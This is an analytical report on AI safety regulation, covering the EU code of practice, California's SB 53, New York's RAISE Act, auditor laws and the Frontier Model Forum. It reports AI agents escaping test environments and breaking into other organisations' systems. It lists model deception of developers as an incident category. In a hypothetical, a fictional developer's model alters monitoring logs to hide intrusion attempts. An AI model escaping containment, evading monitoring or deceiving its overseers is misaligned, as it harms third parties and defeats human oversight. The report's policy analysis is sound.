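A developer that does not sign the code has to demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the developer compares its measures with those in the code and explains why its own approach still meets the law, so it may still have to review the code in detail.

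Developers that don't sign the code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how these developers comply. That reason is fair, but the prospect of more requests also gives developers a reason to sign whether or not they like the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

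"Forcing" seems too strong, since at least one very large company has stayed out for more than a year. But the choice is less free than the one the White House offers, because an American developer that ignores the June order's testing framework doesn't have to explain to the government what it does instead.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

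xAI announced its partial signature in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported at the time. Outlook Business, relaying Reuters, wrote that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. For testing and incident reporting, this makes xAI as much a participant as Google. The Commission notes that xAI has to show that it complies with the law on the other two subjects by alternative means.

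Meta announced before the first list of signatories came out that it would not sign the code, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The big Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing. Meta did sign the White House accord that month, so it isn't opposed to every joint commitment on safety, though no regulator enforces the accord.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the code. By 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began, eight small firms, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The timing suggests the departures may be linked to enforcement, but the Commission's page gives no reason. The firms may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies with no general-purpose model of their own.

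For safety testing, which companies sign matters more than how many. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. Most leading American developers have signed the safety chapter. Losing eight small firms probably doesn't change how many advanced models it covers, but Meta's absence makes more of a difference.

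### From the threshold to the final report

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or within two weeks of knowing that it will. Developers often know before the model meets the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page reproduces the Act's explanation that training a large model takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing power in advance. A developer can therefore know that it will cross the threshold before training starts.

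In its notification, a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but the Commission may reject the argument. The European Commission's *Article 52* page states that the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, so a developer can't avoid the rules by not notifying the Commission. A developer can ask for reassessment only if it has new reasons and at least six months have passed since the designation. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

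A developer can work out for itself whether its model meets this threshold, which is a great advantage over the classified American test of whether a model is "covered". But computing power is a crude measure of danger. The drafting chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

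The other deadlines come from the code. Before releasing a model, a signatory must adopt a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses risks, which risks it considers acceptable and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. It must also submit a report on the model, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). After release, most of the deadlines concern incidents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts an incident as serious if it kills people, badly damages their physical or mental health, or irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. It also counts major security breaches, such as cyberattacks or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute.

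| Step | Deadline | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Two weeks after it meets the threshold, or after the developer knows that it will | AI Act |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Code |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it | Code |
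| Submit the model report | Before release | Code |
| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | Code |
| Send a first report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on severity | Code |
| Send updates | Every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident | Code |
| Send a final report | Within 60 days of resolving it | Code |

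Suppose that Tarn has signed the code. On 11 January 2027 it reserves enough chips to take its next model well past the threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 25 January. If it notifies on that day, it must confirm its framework by 22 February and give it to the AI Office by 1 March. Under the two-week rule alone, the deadline would be 18 May, but both conditions apply, so the earlier date counts. The AI Office would have Tarn's general safety plan three months before release, though the report on the model itself could arrive much later.

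Under this timetable, Tarn gives the AI Office documents but not the model. If the documents are insufficient, the office can carry out its own evaluation. Under the American agreements, by contrast, developers give testers unreleased models, often without safeguards, and publish very little. Documents show a regulator how a developer thinks about risk, but their usefulness depends on whether the developer looked for the right risks.

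If Tarn had not signed the code, only the notification deadline would bind it directly. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the code sets the deadlines for those reports, so Tarn would need to persuade the AI Office that it had reported soon enough. That would be easy if it reported within a week and quite hard if it took three months.

The code also requires signatories to look for incidents they might otherwise miss, by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to report problems. Samwald and colleagues explain that the information leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have overwritten it before noticing anything wrong. The rule is sensible for AI agents, whose records of a long task can be enormous. The code is less demanding about near-misses. Signatories consider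 them when identifying risks, and a near-miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable is a reason to reassess the framework early.

### Since 2 August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. During that year, it treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before European regulators, describes the supervision as very cooperative.

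On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 a developer may have one model fully subject to the rules and an older one with eight months left to comply.

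The first formal requests for information went out within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Talking to the regulator early seems to have spared other companies a formal request, a modest benefit of cooperating.

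The 2026 incidents gave the AI Office its first serious case. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*, both companies had already volunteered explanations, which the AI Office found insufficient.

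This was not formally an investigation as of 4 December, although some press accounts called it one. That day Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the whole code, so signing evidently does not prevent scrutiny by the Commission.

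The hardest legal question is whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, even though the Act has exemptions for research.

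A court may have to decide between the official's position and the lawyers'. Under the official's position, two developers could run the same careless test, and the law would oddly apply only to the one whose agent happened to escape and do damage in Europe. The lawyers' position has a worse result, at least for safety, because a developer could avoid responsibility for its most dangerous model by not selling it yet. The Act's notification rule covers unreleased models to some extent, but notifying the Commission about a model is a much smaller duty than being responsible for an accident with it.

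Even if the Commission clearly won, it would still rely heavily on what developers tell it. Three civil society groups point out in an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to use all its powers where necessary, up to taking a model off the market. The AI Office has started to build other sources of information, with a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. Staffing is another constraint. In 2025 the drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought that UK AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, was better at recruiting experts.

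### The Hiroshima framework

The G7, a group of large democracies, has a reporting framework with no regulator. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the framework, which is named after the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI. Developers can file answers to questions about how they manage the risks of their AI systems. They face no penalty for giving little detail or filing nothing.

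Developers take part in the Hiroshima reporting process by filing answers to its questions, so they can leave by not filing in the next round. Those that don't file don't have to withdraw a signature or give the OECD a reason, whereas a developer that refuses the European code has to explain to the AI Office what it does instead.

The filings also describe how a developer says it handles incidents in general, rather than reporting particular incidents. If Tarn files, other developers might copy a good procedure, but they would not learn that one of Tarn's agents broke into a supplier's system last week. The framework's advantage is that it isn't tied to one market, so a developer that sells nothing in Europe can use it on the same terms as one that does.

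No international arrangement yet combines that reach with the code's incident deadlines. The drafting chairs urged the AI Office to work more closely with other governments, because developers' filings would give it information that nobody else has. Trade secrets limit how much it could share, however. The November newsletter reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and that Virkkunen is raising it at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. The open letter asks the EU to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees an opening in the Democrats' victory in November's US congressional elections, but expects any talks on global rules to take time.

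## State laws: declarations, first filings and deadlines

California and New York now legally require several things that AI developers used to do voluntarily. Both legislatures gave nearly the same reason: major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish how they manage severe risks, but not all of them disclosed enough or did so consistently. The laws apply to any company that passes their thresholds, so a developer can't opt in or out. Its one formal choice is to declare that it will follow a federal incident-reporting standard, if the state has approved one, instead of the state's own reporting rules.

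### Who California's law covers

California's law, SB 53, followed SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a working group to write a policy for the most powerful models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) dates the enactment of SB 53 to 29 September 2025, and the law has been in force since January 2026.

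California law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The computing threshold depends partly on intention. A company that starts a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day, even if the run takes months to reach that number. The count also includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. The law is less clear about a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model. The definition of a frontier model seems to include the computing used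 to train the original, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", so the law probably doesn't cover the small firm.

Frontier developers of every size have three main duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions.

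Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Their model reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

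SB 53 does not clearly require developers to have their models tested by third parties. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, but a developer that used none could presumably say so and comply. Third-party testing before release therefore remains voluntary in California, although large developers must disclose how much of it took place.

By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The classified federal test for a "covered" model, described earlier, would do badly on both criteria.

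### What counts as an incident, and what silence costs

Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents under SB 53:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

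A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from the control of the developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

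These definitions leave out some alarming events. If thieves stole the model weights of Tarn, the fictional developer from earlier sections, and nobody got hurt, Tarn would have no duty to report the theft as an incident of the first kind. The European code counts the theft itself as serious. If one of Tarn's agents escaped and did $900 million of damage to a cloud provider without injuring anyone, the damage would seem not to qualify as the second kind. Tarn would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived Tarn in the way the fourth kind describes.

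A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify the police or another appropriate authority. Cal OES's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an early report with little information could remain the only one. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

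Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This part of the law gives developers no immunity for what they report. Because the attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, can see the reports, a cautious company lawyer would prefer to keep them short.

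Under SB 53, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. For the biggest developers, it is trivial. The penalty section names only large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in yearly revenue must therefore report an incident but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't, though other California laws might still apply.

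No public count of the reports filed under SB 53 exists yet. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of combined, anonymised information. The first one should show roughly how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year, though probably not who reported them.

### Complying through a federal standard

The declaration in SB 53 lets a developer report incidents under one set of rules instead of two. It works in stages, and the state must act first.

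Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that imposes or states standards for reporting critical safety incidents. Those standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document does not need to require any report to California, so a developer relying on it might report only to a federal agency.

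A developer that wants to comply by meeting a federal standard "shall declare its intent to do so" to Cal OES. From then on, the state treats it as complying with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard. The declaration doesn't cover the safety framework, the model reports or the quarterly risk summaries, because those duties are in a different section of the law.

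A developer that declares it will follow a federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law, so declaring is riskier than it may look. Suppose Cal OES designates a federal standard with a five-day deadline, and Tarn declares on 1 March. Tarn discovers an incident on 1 June and reports it to the federal agency on 9 June. It is three days late under the federal standard and has violated SB 53, although without the declaration it would still have had a week left to report to California. If Tarn is a large frontier developer, it probably also faces the $1 million penalty, because the penalty enforces the reporting duty in the section that contains the federal route. If it is smaller, it has still broken the law, but the penalty section doesn't apply to it.

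Because a guidance document can qualify, a declaration could make voluntary federal guidance binding. No federal agency could punish Tarn for ignoring a voluntary text. But once Cal OES had designated that text and Tarn had declared that it would comply by following it, California's attorney general could act on a breach. Of the arrangements described so far, this is the clearest case of a developer choosing a standard and becoming legally answerable for meeting it.

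A developer leaves by declaring to Cal OES that it revokes its intent. The provision requires no reason and sets no notice period, waiting time or limit on how often a developer can switch. A developer that revokes is again subject to California's own deadlines, so some reporting rule always applies to it. Nothing in the provision suggests that revoking cancels an earlier violation.

The wording is slightly awkward when a developer revokes its declaration between discovering an incident and the deadline for reporting it. In the June example, suppose Tarn revoked its declaration on 4 June, three days after discovering the incident and two days before the federal deadline. Tarn is deemed compliant only "until" it revokes, so it would have to report to California by 16 June. But the sentence that makes failing to meet a federal standard a violation has no "until". Read literally, Tarn could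 violate California law on 6 June by missing a deadline under a standard it had already left. A court would more likely conclude that revocation ends both effects, since revoking would otherwise achieve little.

Cal OES must revoke the designation if a federal standard stops meeting the conditions, for example because a new administration weakens it. Developers that relied on the designation then go back to the 15-day rule, and the provision gives them no transition period.

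Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page through which developers file their reports, mentioned none in August 2026. That isn't proof, because the designation would be in a separate regulation. There is also no federal reporting law or regulation for AI developers, so only a guidance document could qualify.

The obvious candidate for designation by Cal OES is the federal agencies' October guidance on control incidents, which covers some events that California's definition leaves out. But reporting under the guidance is voluntary, which is hard to call equivalent to a 15-day deadline. A developer cannot make a declaration until Cal OES designates something.

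New York's law has a similar provision. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the New York office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. Each state designates standards separately, so a declaration in California would not cover a developer in New York, even if both states had approved the same document.

### New York's registration and its 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the condition that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as the California law, and often the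 same sentences. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register by then through an online portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and will oversee developers.

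A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists the company's identity and contact details, along with ownership information if the company is privately or closely held. It does not cover the risks of the developer's models. Developers also pay a share of the department's costs. They must file again at least every two years or when ownership changes, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

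The other duties apply from 1 January and largely match California's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send DIGIT quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law is a little stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that California's law lacks. Developers also need DIGIT's agreement to send summaries less often, whereas California only requires them to specify a reasonable schedule in writing.

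Only large frontier developers must register, but every frontier developer must report incidents, whether or not it has registered. New York defines a frontier developer by computing power. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Qualifying academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities is exempt.

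The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state may also take action against companies that don't register, although a spokesperson declined to explain how. AI Law Wiki gives a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, a figure missing from other accounts of the law. At that rate, a year without filing would cost $365,000, which might not worry a company with $500 million in revenue. The larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are a greater threat.

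No registrations have become public as of 4 December, four weeks before the deadline. Infobae and The Paypers reported the portal's opening but named no company that had registered. New York has no incident reports under the act yet because the duty to file them hasn't begun.

When it does, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger matters more in practice because a company could otherwise delay its report by keeping an internal investigation open, and an investigation into what an agent did over several weeks can easily take longer than three days.

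As in California, a developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to Infobae, this notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. California's law uses similar wording to connect its two deadlines, so a cautious developer would send both the notice and the report there too.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
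|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours, plus the 72-hour report |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
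| Yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's short deadline gives the state a better chance of acting while an incident is still under way, but the first reports will often be incomplete and sometimes wrong. California's 15 days give developers time to write a better account, though the incident may be over by the time the state receives it. A developer active in both states will probably write its first report for New York and reuse it for California, so the shorter deadline may in practice determine when both states receive reports.

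New York's secrecy protections for developers are somewhat weaker. Its incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, but DIGIT can share them with other government bodies at its discretion. DIGIT "may consider" the risk to trade secrets, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" it. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Private individuals can't sue under the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Davis Polk describes the attorney general's powers as applying to large frontier developers, so smaller ones may again be required to report incidents but face no penalty if they don't.

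WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, with more staff to join over the following weeks and months. DIGIT will also work with a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the yearly budget that the Associated Press gives for the federal testing centre, though the $55 million may have to last for years. Press accounts of the launch mention no duty for developers to give the Binghamton centre their unreleased models. If they have no such duty, its pre-release testing will depend on their consent, as the federal centre's does.

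### Auditors in California and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about the people who audit AI developers. SB 813 is about identifying good auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. CIO Dive described the laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for these auditors and develop procedures for suspending or removing any that don't meet them. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

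Verification is optional. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says the law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California.

The benefit to a developer is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Tarn could show the court that it had commissioned a proper audit, and the court could give this a lot of weight or very little. An audit might even hurt Tarn if the auditor had warned about the fault that later caused the harm and Tarn had done nothing. This risk gives developers some reason to avoid thorough audits.

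An earlier draft offered developers much more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which preserves the bill's drafting history, shows that the draft would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for developers of certified models. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have been close to a safe harbour, and a strong reason to volunteer. But because developers would have been paying for such a valuable certification, they would also have been strongly tempted to look for a lenient certifier. The final law avoids that problem, but few developers will seek verification just for its effect in court.

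Developers can still pay these organisations reasonable market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer can replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. To join, an auditor pays a yearly fee, provides information that the agency publishes, and receives a registration number to display in its advertising. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor that checked only whether Tarn kept the promises in the White House accord might therefore not need to register.

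Registered auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. They can't audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't retaliate against whistleblowers. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

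Legislators weakened one safeguard before the law passed. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for Tarn can approve its controls and apply for a job there days later, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents this.

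California's timetable is also rather slow. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before the registry has to open. By then the industry may have settled on what an AI audit involves, and California may mostly end up recognising existing practice instead of shaping it.

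Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to those in California's law but adds independent audits of whether developers comply. Infobae and The Paypers report that the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Neither gives a separate start date for the audits, so the first audit may be due later.

### One developer under two laws

The example of Tarn illustrates how the California and New York rules apply together. It assumes that Tarn is based in California, had revenue of $300 million in 2026, and has no models in New York until it releases one there. It leaves out Illinois and assumes that neither state changes its law or designates a federal standard.

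| Date | What happens | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Tarn starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations | Tarn is a frontier developer | No duties yet |
| 20 April 2027 | The run passes 10^26 operations | Tarn must report incidents involving the model within 15 days | No duties yet |
| October 2027 | Tarn's revenue for the year passes $500 million | No change | No change |
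| 1 January 2028 | A new calendar year begins | Tarn is a large frontier developer: it must have a published framework and send risk summaries, and penalties now apply | No duties yet |
| 1 March 2028 | Tarn releases the model in both states | Full model report due by release | Disclosure statement due before release; framework and full model report due by release; incident deadlines apply |
| 10 April 2028, 9 a.m. | Engineers find strong signs that the model has deceived Tarn | Report due by 25 April | Report due by 9 a.m. on 13 April |

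The first two dates differ because of how the terms are defined. Tarn becomes a frontier developer on 1 February because of what it intends to do. But the reporting duty covers incidents with "frontier models", which are models the developer has trained with more than 10^26 operations. An incident in March 2027, when the training run is half finished, may therefore fall outside the duty, although a regulator could argue that a model on course to pass the threshold already counts.

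Nothing changes for Tarn in October 2027, because the revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. Tarn has about three months to prepare before it becomes a large frontier developer, and it needs that time because California gives no grace period for publishing a framework. A developer can also leave the category without any declaration. If Tarn's revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, it would stop being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. It would still have to report incidents, but it would again face no SB 53 penalty for failing to do so.

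New York's rules don't apply to Tarn until March 2028, because it has no frontier model in the state before then. If it had trained the model in a data centre in Buffalo, the rules would have applied from the start of the project. Its first disclosure statement would have been due when it became a large frontier developer, or perhaps slightly before, because the state requires the statement before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a model there.

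The incident on 10 April is of the fourth kind. During ordinary work, not in a test, the model has been altering the logs that Tarn uses to monitor it, to hide attempts to break into outside networks. Tarn's lawyers open a formal review, which confirms this on 14 April. New York's deadline has passed by then, because it runs from the morning of the 10th, when the engineers knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If Tarn waited for its review before reporting, it would be at least a day late and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

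California's deadline runs from when Tarn "discovers" the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. The deadline is 25 April if counted from the engineers' finding and 29 April if counted from the end of the review. Tarn would be wise to use the earlier date, and has little reason not to, since it has already written a report for New York. If Tarn had also signed the European code and the incident counted as serious under it, Tarn would have had between two and 15 days to report to the AI Office.

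Suppose that at noon on 15 April Tarn learns that one of the networks controls equipment in a hospital and that patients are in immediate danger. It must tell an appropriate authority by noon on 16 April. It may also amend the report it sent to New York, but neither state requires it to. Without an amendment, DIGIT might learn about the hospital only if that authority passed the news on.

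## Testing and information sharing run by the developers

Under the state laws, incident reports go to officials, who have no duty to pass the details on to other developers. Developers have some of their own channels for warning one another about dangers, and they have begun to let outsiders, and occasionally rivals, test their models without government involvement. These arrangements can start quickly because they need no legislation, but they consist largely of agreements between competitors, which antitrust law restricts.

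### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is a nonprofit of the legal type that American trade associations use. According to its *Our mission* page, its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. As of May 2026, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in 2024, lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record that includes publishing guidelines for managing severe risks, supporting outside evaluations, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a model's release. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

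For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If Tarn, the fictional developer, applied in January 2027, its model would have to outperform every other model that had been in wide use since January 2026. This threshold rises as the field advances, whereas California's threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same until the law changes. A member could drop below the Forum's threshold just by falling behind, and the published criteria don't cover what would happen then.

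They also don't explain how a member can leave. The three-year funding commitment is the closest thing to an exit rule, and it is unclear whether Tarn could resign after one year if it kept paying.

### What the members share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), signs that a particular attacker is active, and a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

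Sharing does not seem to be required. The Frontier Model Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and its February 2026 *Progress Update* says the agreement "enables" signatories to share. That suggests that members get permission and some legal protection, then decide for themselves what to share. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

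The agreement is stricter about how recipients use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If Tarn told Google about a jailbreak, Google could use the information to fix its own model but presumably not to win over Tarn's customers.

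By February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no numbers and doesn't identify which company shared what. It also depends on its members for money, so its account is decent evidence that some sharing happens but weak evidence about how much, or whether members share what embarrasses them most.

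Suppose Tarn is a member and discovers that one of its agents has broken into a supplier's system. The agreement seems to let Tarn tell the other members, since autonomy is one of the capabilities it covers. But its categories cover the weaknesses and abilities of models, so Tarn could describe the technique the agent used and leave out the break-in. The other members could then check their own agents for the same behaviour. xAI and Nvidia were not members as of May 2026, so they would have heard nothing from the Forum, though both later signed the White House accord in September. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

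The Forum distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting, by which it means formal notices to an authority. It argues that near-misses and minor incidents usually belong in voluntary channels, because a legal duty to report them would give officials so many reports that the serious cases would be hard to spot. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

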